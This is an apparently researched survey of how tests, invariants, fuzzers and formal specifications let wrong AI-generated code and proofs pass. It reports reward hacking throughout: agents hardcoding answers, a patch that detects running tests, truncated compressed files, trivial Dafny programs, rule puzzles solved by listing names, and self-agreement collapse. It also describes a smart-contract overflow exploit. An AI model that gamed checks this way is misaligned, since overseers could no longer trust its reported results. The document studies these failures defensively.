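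A third possibility is that nobody thought to test something. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous human supervision, and the compiler passed every test in an established suite of more than 900 programs. On *SpecBench* it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all the failures were programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The established suite contained only valid programs, so the compiler could pass it without detecting errors. The model was probably able to write these checks, because spotting an extra argument is much easier than compiling the program. The true gap between visible and hidden results may be larger than 14.5 points, since about half of the hidden tests came from the same established suite.

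The right remedy for a gap depends on its cause, which hidden tests alone can't identify. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 hard programming problems and let them read and edit the test files. The researchers hid up to ten tests per problem, then compared the hidden tests with a language-model judge that read the submitted code.

The hidden tests added little. On the 145 problems with unambiguous answers, nine solutions by three commercial agents passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test, and four of those were honest attempts that failed only one. Claude Code also submitted three shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem but passed every visible and hidden test. The best judges made no known errors on these problems. However, this comparison of tests and judges is based on only 12 confirmed cases of hacking or shortcuts, and people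 mostly reviewed solutions that an automated method had already flagged, so they could have missed others.

Gabor and colleagues picked their hidden tests at random from the same suite as the visible tests, which probably explains why the hidden tests revealed so much less than those in *SpecBench*. Tests chosen this way can catch an agent that memorizes answers, but they can't catch a mistake on a kind of input that the whole suite lacks.

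### How many wrong solutions do real test suites accept?

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark in which models try to fix real bugs in open-source projects, and the fixes are graded with the projects' own tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model to write patches that would pass those tests without fixing the bug. On 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%), at least one patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the real fix. The first version of the audit reported 14 tasks (28.6%), but on three of them the only patches that passed were the real fix or equivalent to it. One of the genuine exploits checked whether either of two test functions was running, and changed the program's behaviour only then.

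The 22.4% rate is for attacks by Claude Sonnet 4, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 57.8%. Both models could see part of the real fix, and without it Sonnet 5.5 reached 32.0%. Some patches that differ from the real fix may still be correct. The rates with part of the fix visible drop to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 if only differences on inputs described in the bug report count. All the tasks came from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so these figures may not hold for the whole benchmark.

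These attackers had instructions to cheat. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, looked instead at ordinary attempts that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, a language model wrote new tests for requirements that the solution might violate. The researchers kept a test only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it, and a second model checked that it required nothing beyond the task description. Of 4,487 passing attempts, 34.4% failed at least one of these new tests, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. In one case, a model had to write compressed snapshots, and a test compared their sizes. The model cut off the end of a valid compressed file to make it smaller, which made it impossible to decompress.

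How common such failures are depends on what counts as one. As Rajan notes, the *TestJack* method rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks. Rajan's own audit of DeepSWE found that 542 of 1,344 passing patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement. But it confirmed only 12 as wrong, because it required three model reviews to agree. The two studies used different models and attempts, and Rajan describes the 12 as a lower bound. The studies seem to disagree more about which differences from the reference are errors than about how often they occur.

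Improving a test suite takes a lot of work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in another popular benchmark, which took 23 engineers 404 hours of review. Insufficient tests were the main defect in only 34 of the 480. One of these tasks asked for a cache, and its tests accepted one that never stored anything. The engineers discarded nearly all of the 34 instead of writing new tests. When Rajan attacked 100 of the tasks that survived the clean-up, 23 accepted a wrong patch, including a query rewriter that was just a table of the 16 tested queries. Automating the repairs is also difficult. In Rajan's experiments, 61.9% of the new tests that a language model wrote failed on the correct patch.

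About 400 of the 480 tasks had the opposite defect, which could make correct solutions fail. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found the same problem in SWE-Gym, a set of tasks for training agents, where at least one auditing model confirmed such a defect in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks. Rejecting correct solutions also makes exploits more common among the solutions that pass. Suppose 10% of attempts are correct and another 1% are wrong but accepted. If the checker accepts every correct solution, about 9% of accepted solutions are wrong, but if it rejects nine in ten correct solutions, half are.

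An agent that keeps trying until it passes may also cheat when honest attempts fail. *EvilGenie* included nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers. OpenAI's Codex hardcoded the expected answers on four of those nine, but on only one of the other 145. Nine problems are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the other two agents showed the same pattern.

### Does training make the exploits worse?

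If tests accept wrong code, reinforcement learning might teach a model to produce more of it. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, preregistering the main analysis before the results came in. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 short Python problems. One copy earned rewards for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set of generated tests, about 105 per problem.

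After 400 training steps, the copy trained on the weak tests was only 0.20 points worse on new problems, and the data ruled out a deficit above 0.75 points with 95% confidence. But its training score was misleadingly high, at 8.37 points above the other copy's. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded solutions that failed the generated tests and classed 48% as wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the generated tests, disputed conventions or time limits.

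The share of rewarded solutions that were false accepts didn't grow during training, and it didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other small models either. This counts against the worry that training will raise the rate of false accepts faster than the rate of correct answers, at least for models of this size. The untrained models already gave most of the wrong answers. Zhang drew 16 solutions per problem before training and used them to predict on which problems false accepts would later earn rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A developer could therefore find the weakest test suites before training with little compute.

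The training method helps explain the result. It compares eight attempts at the same problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A correct solution and a false accept earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either. It pushes specifically towards wrong code only when every passing attempt in the group is wrong, which happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing attempt. Zhang's models made ordinary mistakes that happened to pass, and a search of their code found no sign of deliberate, reusable tricks, which training could reinforce more strongly. Larger models on longer tasks could behave differently.

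### Reusing the same tests

Even a large and representative test set becomes unreliable if an optimizer keeps using its scores to decide what to try next. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) studies how quickly this happens, assuming that the n test examples are a random sample of the cases that matter. Each query asks for an average over the sample, such as the fraction of examples that a program gets right, and the error is the difference between that average and the true one.

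For a single program chosen in advance, the chance of an error larger than τ is at most 2e^(−2nτ²). For k programs chosen in advance, the chance that any of them has such an error is at most k times as large. It becomes small once τ is somewhat above √(ln k / 2n). Ignoring constants, the largest error is therefore about

√(ln k / n) if the queries are fixed in advance, and √(k / n) if each can depend on earlier answers.

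*Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) states the same bound for fixed queries. The adaptive formula reflects Dwork and colleagues' finding that the data needed can grow in proportion to the number of queries when the scores are exact. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 queries, the error is about 0.03 for fixed queries and could reach 0.32 for adaptive ones.

A simple attack shows where the extra error comes from. Imagine a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips, so that no method can do better than 50% on new questions. An optimizer submits 1,000 sets of random answers. Most score within a percentage point of 50%, but each score shows whether that set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more or less often than chance. The optimizer reverses the answers in every set that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote on each question. The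 combined answers score about 60% on the test and still 50% on new questions. Something similar happens in Kaggle's machine-learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit models to a public leaderboard. When the organizers score the final entries on fresh data, they often find substantial overfitting to the leaderboard.

Adding noise to the scores makes this attack much weaker. If the test's owner adds a random error of about five points to each score, the optimizer can barely tell which sets did better than chance, and the majority vote scores only about 51%. An optimizer could average the noise away by submitting the same answers many times, so the noise must increase with the number of queries allowed. Dwork and colleagues proved that, with suitable noise, the data needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of adaptive queries. Doubling the test set then allows about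 four times as many queries at the same accuracy, instead of twice as many. Limiting how often the optimizer can adapt also helps. If it submits its queries in a few large batches, the data needed grows with the number of batches and only logarithmically with the number of queries.

Noise is less useful for software tests. A developer usually wants a program to pass every test, and five points of noise would hide the difference between 95% and 100%. Programmers also choose tests by hand, so the tests aren't a random sample of the ways people will use the program. And the theory assumes that the optimizer sees only scores, but a coding agent can often read the tests, as the one that built the lookup-table compiler did.

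## Do invariants hold up better than examples?

A coding agent that can read a test suite can store the expected answers, but an invariant contains no answers to store. For example, a file-compression program should satisfy

decompress(compress(x)) = x for every file x.

A checker can test this equation on as many files as it can generate, including kinds nobody thought to write down. The model in *TestJack* that cut off the end of a compressed file to make it smaller would have failed immediately. However, the equation only relates one output to another and doesn't specify what either should be. A program that "compresses" every file by leaving it unchanged satisfies the equation but saves no space.

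*An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Savitha Ravi and Michael Coblenz, SPLASH 2025) compared unit tests, which usually check an example that a programmer chose, with property-based tests, which check an invariant on generated inputs. When the researchers seeded programs with small faults, the average property-based test caught about 50 times as many as the average unit test. Some of this advantage comes from running each property-based test on many inputs, but 76% of the faults that these tests caught showed up within the first 20 inputs. Seeded faults are easier to catch than exploits, though, because no optimizer has selected them for getting past the tests.

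### How a fuzzer searches for violations

The software blog Made of Bugs treats property-based testing and fuzzing as the same activity. Both need a program, a property and a strategy for finding inputs that might violate the property. Fuzzers traditionally look only for crashes, but a programmer can make any violation cause a crash by adding an assertion, a line that stops the program if a condition is false.

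A coverage-guided fuzzer testing a program that opens images might work like this:

1. It starts with a few sample inputs, such as a small valid image.
2. It picks one and alters it at random, perhaps by flipping some bits or deleting a block.
3. It runs the program on the altered file and records which branches of the code the program takes.
4. If the file reached a new branch, the fuzzer adds it to the collection, so that later rounds can alter it further.
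5. If the program crashed or an assertion failed, the fuzzer saves the file and reports a bug.

Step 4 makes this an optimizer instead of a random guesser. If a bug lies behind a check for four particular bytes, random guessing would take about four billion tries to reach it. But if the program compares the bytes one at a time, each correct byte opens a new branch, and the fuzzer keeps the file that reached it. If the fuzzer alters only the right bytes, it then needs about 256 tries per byte, or roughly a thousand in total.

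### The cost of finding the next bug

Even with this guidance, finding new bugs quickly takes more and more computing power. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost 300 open-source programs, using LibFuzzer and AFL. They estimated the effect of extra machines by speeding up the recorded runs, which assumes that machines share their discoveries instantly. By this estimate, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find the same bugs that one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But each doubling of the machines added about as many new bugs as the previous doubling, or fewer, so finding new bugs at a steady rate requires exponentially more computing power.

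Their explanation starts with a simpler fuzzer that generates inputs without feedback. If each input has probability pᵢ of triggering bug i, the expected number of bugs found after n inputs is

Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

The fuzzer will probably miss a bug while n is far below 1/pᵢ and will almost certainly have found it once n is far above that. Suppose the bugs' probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many are near one in a million as near one in a thousand. Each doubling of n then uncovers the same number of new bugs. When Böhme and Falk simulated a thousand bugs distributed this way, they got curves much like the ones they had measured. Code coverage seems to follow a similar pattern. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which coverage grew roughly with the logarithm of time.

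When a developer uses an invariant as a specification, the fuzzer becomes part of the checker, and the compute it needs limits how strict the checker can be. A program that breaks the invariant on one input in a million has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 random tests. An agent rewarded for passing has little incentive to fix such a fault. If the agent knows how the checker generates inputs, it could also confine the program's faults to inputs that the checker never tries.

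Property-based tests are hard to write because the programmer has to think of a general property and a good way to generate inputs, but language models can now help with both. A coding agent instructed to write such tests has found bugs in widely downloaded Python packages, and the maintainers acknowledged them. This doesn't contradict Böhme and Falk's finding that new bugs take exponentially more computing power to find, because they measured that by running the same fuzzer faster. Practitioners who discussed their results pointed out that better ways of altering inputs could reduce the computing power needed by orders of magnitude. An agent that reads the code may likewise find bugs that are obvious from the code but that a fuzzer rarely triggers. Counting the bugs an agent has found doesn't show whether it also needs exponentially more computing power to find the next one. To test that,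 someone would have to give one agent two, four and eight times as much computing power and see how many new bugs each doubling adds.

### Invariants against attackers

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer digital money. Attackers can read the code and have strong incentives to get around its invariants. If an assertion fails during a transaction, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, so an invariant written as an assertion can stop a theft in progress.

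In *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested 23 types of invariant against 27 real attacks that had cost more than $2 billion. For each contract, their tool used 70% of the earlier transactions to set limits, such as the largest normal withdrawal. They then checked whether the resulting invariants would have blocked the attack, and judged by hand whether an attacker who knew about an invariant could have adapted and made a similar profit.

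| Invariant | Attacks blocked, out of 27 | Blocked attacks that could still succeed after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the gas available when a call starts | 18 | 17 |
| Upper limit on values that affect a transfer | 18 | 6 |
| Limit on tokens leaving in one call | 17 | 5 |
| Only a user's own account may call, not another contract | 15 | 0 |
| Limit on the gas a call uses up | 15 | 0 |
| No deposit and withdrawal in one block with the same originator | 11 | 1 |
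| No deposit and withdrawal in one block with the same immediate caller | 9 | 7 |

Users pay for computation on Ethereum, the blockchain in the study, in units called gas. An attacker can choose how much gas to send with a call, so a limit on the starting amount is easy to get around. The amount a call uses depends on the work it does, and a complicated attack needs a lot of work.

The last two rows differ only in whether the contract checks the immediate caller or the originator. An attacker can presumably change the immediate caller by routing calls through several contracts, but the originator stays the same throughout a transaction. Splitting the attack into separate transactions would often make it fail, because 17 of the 27 attacks used flash loans, which the borrower must repay within a single transaction.

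The rule against calls from other contracts works for a similar reason, since many attacks need a contract to carry out a long series of steps. But its strength depended on how Ethereum worked at the time, and Chen and colleagues warned that a planned upgrade would let attackers bypass it completely.

Combining invariants stopped more attacks. One combination stopped 23 of the 27 attacks but also blocked 4% of ordinary transactions on average. Another stopped 20 attacks and blocked only 0.28% of ordinary transactions.

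Finding a suitable invariant before an attack is much harder than finding one afterwards. *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (Bobadilla, Afrin et al., 2026) describes a 2018 attack on BeautyChain, a digital currency, with a reported loss of about $900 million. One of its functions paid the same amount to several people. It multiplied the amount by the number of recipients and checked that the sender could afford the total. The attacker named two recipients and an amount of 2²⁵⁵. The total, 2²⁵⁶, was one more than the largest number the program could store, so it wrapped around to zero. The check passed, and the function credited both recipients with the full amount. A one-line invariant limiting the amount to the largest storable number divided by the number of recipients would have stopped the attack.

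The researchers wrote invariants like this one for 28 past attacks, and all 28 worked. Their method guaranteed that success rate, because they knew how each attack worked and included only cases where they had found an invariant that stopped it. They found none for 25 other attacks, partly because they allowed themselves only eight hours per case. Three automated tools together recovered only two of the 28 invariants.

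The invariants also interfered with honest users. When Bobadilla and colleagues replayed 108,637 earlier transactions, the invariants left 98.3% unchanged, but 93% of the transactions came from two busy contracts. On the other contracts, the invariants changed the outcome of about 19% of transactions. Some of these were earlier attacks or misuse, but most came from contracts where the researchers judged their own invariant too strict. For example, one invariant locked out the bot that performed a fund's routine maintenance.

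### Rules that must survive renaming

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested an invariant as a training reward, using logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle lists features of several trains' cars and gives each train's direction, east or west. The model has to find a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

People can write the same rule in many ways, so a checker can't just compare the model's answer with a stored one. The usual checker instead applies the model's rule to the listed trains and checks whether it gets every direction right. This accepts an answer that only lists the eastbound trains by name, which is what some models gave. Others wrote something that looked like a rule but named specific cars, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1, or car 10_1", and so on.

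A genuine rule doesn't depend on what the trains are called. Helff and colleagues therefore renamed every train and car, kept their features and directions, and applied the same answer again. A rule such as "has a red car" still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails.

They ran the two checks on models' answers to 1,000 puzzles of increasing difficulty. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, gave 368 answers that passed the usual check but failed after renaming, while GPT-5 gave only four. Almost all the shortcuts occurred in the harder half of the puzzles. On the hardest quarter, GPT-5 nano found a genuine rule for only 3% of puzzles and used a shortcut on 74%, so about 96% of its answers that passed the usual check were wrong.

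Giving a model more time to reason increased both genuine solutions and shortcuts. GPT-5 mini used no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle setting and more than 80 at the highest. Over the same range, its success on the hardest puzzles rose from 8% to 44%.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because none of the models without it used any. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods, so they had to presume which of its models had this training. Two open models that did have it, Olmo 3 7B and 32B, also used no shortcuts. Olmo 3.1 32B, which had the same kind of training for longer, used 13.

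Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model the same way, except that they rewarded one using the usual checker and the other using the renaming check. The first copy's scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. Its score on the usual check then kept rising while its score after renaming levelled off. By step 500, the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. For the copy trained with renaming, the gap stayed near zero.

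Renaming therefore removed the incentive to list labels, at least for one small model on one kind of puzzle. The experiment provides less evidence about other exploits, because the second copy's reference score was also the score it was optimizing. A model could still describe each eastbound train by its own combination of features and join the descriptions with "or". That answer would still hold after renaming without capturing the general pattern, and both scores would rise.

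### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A model that can reliably solve a problem should give the same answer each time. This is also an invariant, and it is attractive as a reward because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each mathematics problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every attempt that matched it.

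At first this worked well. On two of three training sets, the model's best accuracy on new problems roughly matched that of a model trained with the true answers. On DAPO, the third and harder set, accuracy rose until somewhere between steps 400 and 600, then collapsed while the agreement reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This maximizes the reward because identical answers always agree.

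The early improvement has a simple explanation. A model's most common answer is right more often than a single attempt, so training it to give that answer every time raises its accuracy. But the same process entrenches mistakes. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to some question 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and a third answer 25% of the time. If the reward for an answer is its chance of matching another attempt, the average reward is

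0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345.

Training makes answers with above-average rewards more common. The wrong answer, at 0.40, gains the most, while the right answer, at 0.35, is barely above average. As the wrong answer spreads, the average reward rises past the right answer's share, and training then makes the right answer rarer too.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse this process in a simplified model of training on a single question. They prove that without enough pressure to keep answers varied, training almost always settles on whichever answer was most common at the start. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result for majority voting. Both results hold whether or not the most common answer is right.

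These proofs explain why a model gets stuck on a wrong answer to one question. In the collapse on DAPO, the model went further and gave the same answer to different questions, including ones it had previously answered correctly. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on hard problems, repeating one answer is easier to learn than mathematics. When they trained on only 30 problems, the model settled on a consistent answer to each, the reward gave it nothing more to learn from, and accuracy stayed high. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that a model could also keep most of its reasoning intact and insert a consistent wrong answer at the end. The model's performance on other tasks, such as coding, hardly changed, so a developer testing only those tasks could miss the collapse.

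Several remedies delay or prevent the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO with known answers, which let them stop training near the peak. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also prevented the collapse for three passes through the data. Hwang and Hwang gave a smaller model a bonus for rare answers, which kept more correct answers among its samples. The model became more likely to get a problem right at least once in 32 attempts, but less likely to get it right on a single attempt. A bonus that rewards rare answers whether or not they are correct can't overturn a wrong majority. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes later methods that step in when correct answers start to disappear or that also require agreement across related questions. These methods reduce the problem, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

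### Why one check resists and the other collapses

Renaming alone isn't enough to make a specification hard to exploit. It doesn't affect the rule "every train goes east", just as rewording a mathematics problem doesn't affect a stock answer. The trains checker rejects this rule because some trains in the puzzle go west. The known directions rule out answers that ignore the puzzle, and renaming rules out answers that merely copy the directions. An answer that passes both checks has to use the trains' features in some way, which is much closer to the intended task.

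Self-agreement has nothing comparable to the known directions. The model produces both the answers and the majority that the checker compares them with, so it can raise its reward by changing the majority instead of solving the problem. Shafayat and colleagues prevented this by collecting the majority answers once, from the starting model, and keeping them fixed throughout training. Many of these answers were presumably wrong, but training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the best that the changing majority had achieved. Giving the same answer to every problem no longer earned a high reward, because the fixed answers differed between problems. As with any set of examples, the reward still favoured a mistake wherever the stored answer was wrong.

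## What does a formal specification prevent, and what gets through?

When a checker tests an invariant on generated inputs, a program can still violate the invariant on inputs the checker never tries. A sound proof covers every input, so the only exploits left are programs that have the proved property but don't achieve the intended goal.

### Preconditions, postconditions and proofs

A formal specification of a program usually has two parts. The precondition describes the inputs that the program must handle, and the postcondition describes what must be true of the output. If P is the precondition, Q the postcondition and f the program, a proof establishes that

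for every input x, if P(x) is true, then Q(x, f(x)) is true.

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects thousands of formal specifications for language models to satisfy with code and proofs. One is for a function that adds two binary numbers, each stored as a list of digits. The precondition is that both lists contain only zeros and ones. The postcondition is that the result contains only zeros and ones and equals the sum of the inputs. If someone calls the function on a list containing a 7, the proof guarantees nothing about the result.

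A finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs because it follows the structure of the program. Suppose a function finds the largest number in a non-empty list by going through the list and storing the largest number so far. The proof uses a loop invariant, a condition that holds after every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that after i numbers, the stored number is the largest of the first i. This is true after the first number. If it is true after i numbers, it is also true after i + 1, because the function compares the next number with the stored one and keeps the larger. It is therefore true at the end of a list of any length.

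In Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, the programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants next to the code, and an automated solver tries to complete the proof. In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, a person or a language model writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. An optimizer may find a way around the checker, but that is a separate problem from a weak specification.

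The guarantee covers only what the specification states. In the binary addition example, the lists start with the least significant digit, so a function could add a million zeros to the end of every answer without changing its value, and the postcondition would still hold.

### Training a model against Dafny

Max Tan's 2026 MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, shows what can happen when reinforcement learning uses weak statements. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Dafny tasks derived from APPS, a collection of programming exercises. The model attempted each task eight times. A program earned full reward if Dafny verified it and partial reward if it compiled but did not verify.

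Before training, the average reward on held-out tasks was 2.2% of the maximum. It peaked at 58.1% at step 430 and had fallen to 53.9% when training stopped at step 500, after about 200,000 calls to the verifier. Over those last 70 steps, the reward on the training tasks rose from 59.5% to 75.2%, which suggests overfitting to those tasks. These results can't show whether the model was exploiting the specifications, because the same verifier scored both sets of tasks and there was no stricter reference score.

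Tan therefore read some of the programs. As training went on, the model's additions became very short and changed little from one checkpoint to the next. In one task, about packing cowbells, the conditions in the specification were just these, where "requires" marks a precondition and "ensures" a postcondition:

```
requires ValidInput(n, k, L)
ensures result >= 0
```

The model's whole program was `result := 0;`, which ignores its input. Dafny verified it because the specification required a non-negative result, and zero is not negative. A longer or stricter proof search would not have helped, because the program meets the specification.

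Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm with sides a and b. Its specification defined a helper function and then used it in the postcondition:

```
RemainingFarmArea(a, b) = a * b - a - b + 1
ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)
```

The model returned `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`. For a 5 by 4 farm, this gives 20 − 5 − 4 + 1 = 12, as the specification's formula requires. Unlike the cowbell program, this one is useful to somebody who only wants the area, but it fails Tan's goal of teaching the model to work out programs for itself. Even so, a model that had worked out the formula would also have written a single line, so this exploit is much milder than returning zero.

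Both examples come from the five held-out prompts that Tan logged at each checkpoint. Five prompts are enough to show that the exploits happened, but far too few to estimate how much of the 58.1% came from exploits. Some of that reward also came from programs that compiled but did not verify.

Tan next tried to remove the weak specifications by having Claude Opus 4.5 rate every Dafny task in Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark on difficulty, how faithful the specification was to the exercise, and how much of the solution the specification gave away. The filter kept 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from APPS. On the filtered tasks, the held-out reward started at 0.3%, peaked at 24.7% at step 120 and ended at 9.7% at step 150.

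The filter removed easy tasks along with badly specified ones, and Tan also added tasks from other sources and changed the output format, so the difference between 58.1% and 24.7% doesn't measure how much the model had been cheating. The later fall to 9.7% wasn't overoptimization, because the reward on the training tasks fell too, from 19.7% to 9.0%. Tan thinks the model had fewer successes to learn from on the stricter tasks.

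A later run verified 31.1% of the held-out filtered tasks, but it used a 30-billion-parameter model and a different training set-up. It also allowed up to four attempts and showed the model Dafny's error messages after each failure. Tan warns against crediting the gain to the error messages alone. In the logged held-out runs, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt, before the model had seen any messages about its program.

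Language models had written or translated many of these specifications, but people make the same mistakes. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of their translated specifications and found a handful with trivial solutions. Some had lost a condition in translation, and others were already incomplete when people wrote them.

### Theorems that are easier than the problem

The same thing happens in mathematics, where provers now attempt problems that have been open for decades. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open problems, requires formal proofs because most open problems need a general proof and have no final answer that a program could check. If the Lean kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, but it may not match the original problem. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, uses the word "misformalization"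 for a statement that does not capture the intended mathematics.

In a well-known case from November 2025, Aristotle, a prover built by the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of problem 124, one of the hundreds of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems, commented in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, an online discussion opened by Nguyễn (2025). He explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. The proof did not appear to resolve the harder version, which is in the original paper.

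Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős left out a key hypothesis when he restated the problem, so the result followed from a known theorem called Brown's criterion. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found the proof, which took a few hours. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the problem. If so, the optimizer did exactly what the text required, and the mistake was in the text. The Lean statement also had an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

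In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle together settled Erdős problem 728, which concerns when one product of factorials divides another. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system. But the original wording was vague, and the first AI proof settled a reading that Erdős may not have intended.

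Formalizing a problem sometimes exposes a gap in its original statement. Problem 978 asked, for certain polynomials f, whether infinitely many of the values f(n) are "(k − 2)-power-free", meaning not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. People who tried to formalize the problem found that it needed several more conditions. One excludes polynomials whose values are all divisible by the (k − 2)th power of the same prime, because the answer for them is trivially no. A mathematician would probably have ignored those polynomials without comment, but a prover may use one as a counterexample.

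Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 misformalizations. At least 83% of them arose when someone translated an accurate description into an inaccurate formal statement. The project regularly runs provers on the whole collection, looking for both proofs and disproofs, and people who inspect the results mostly find faulty statements.

This is the same effect that makes false accepts common on hard tasks. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that a proof-search agent attempted all 353 Erdős statements then in the collection and resolved nine, about 2.5%. If another 17 statements, about 5% of the collection, had been wrong in a way that made them easy to prove, about two thirds of the agent's successes would have been spurious. This share should fall as provers improve and solve more of the correctly stated problems.

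Mathematicians can reduce the risk by checking statements before anyone tries to prove them. More than a third of *Formal Conjectures* consists of small test statements and supporting facts, which check that definitions behave as expected. Someone who defines "prime", for example, might prove that 7 is prime and 1 isn't. Epoch AI took most of the statements in its *FrontierMath Erdős* from this collection. It formalized the remaining 17 problems itself, and Bloom checked that each statement was faithful to the original.

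Writing the statement in advance also prevents a prover from choosing a convenient one. When OpenAI formalized its proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, it used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures* and changed only details such as names and notation. Proofs of two other major results, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem, also used statements added to it before the results were announced.

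### When the optimizer writes the specification

These safeguards disappear if one model writes both the theorem and the proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from the benchmark FaithformBench. The benchmark's researchers gave Kimina, a model that translates mathematics into Lean, a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. Kimina's translation made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the precondition is never true. The theorem is therefore vacuously true, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

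All the specially trained translation models in that benchmark sometimes turned false steps into provable statements, and the models that were best at translating correct statements did this the most. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent wrote Lean statements of graduate-level mathematics. Lean accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful. Checking specifications with a language model helps only partly; in a study of specifications for Rust programs, language models missed a quarter of the failures. Tan's filter relied on similar ratings, so some weak specifications probably got through it.

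A formal model of existing software may also misdescribe the program. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database etcd implements Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent. Claude returned essentially the model printed in the original Raft paper, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with etcd's code. Formal models written by leading language models scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real program. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a formal model mechanically, because fixing an error in a translation rule fixes it everywhere the rule is used.

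They also point out that an agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken the theorem. A weakened theorem is harder to notice than a weakened test suite, because far fewer people can read formal statements than tests.

### Verified systems under attack

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that compilation preserves a program's meaning. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it alongside other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers and looked for differences in the output. Over three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested had some. The few they found in CompCert were outside the part the proof covered. After its developers fixed them, about six CPU-years of testing produced no case of CompCert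 generating wrong code, a result no other compiler in the study matched.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. They came from mistaken assumptions about things like the network and the file system, from errors in the specifications, and from the verification tools. None was in the verified protocols. Like the CompCert results, this suggests that the proofs removed the errors they were meant to remove, and that the remaining errors were in parts the proofs didn't cover.

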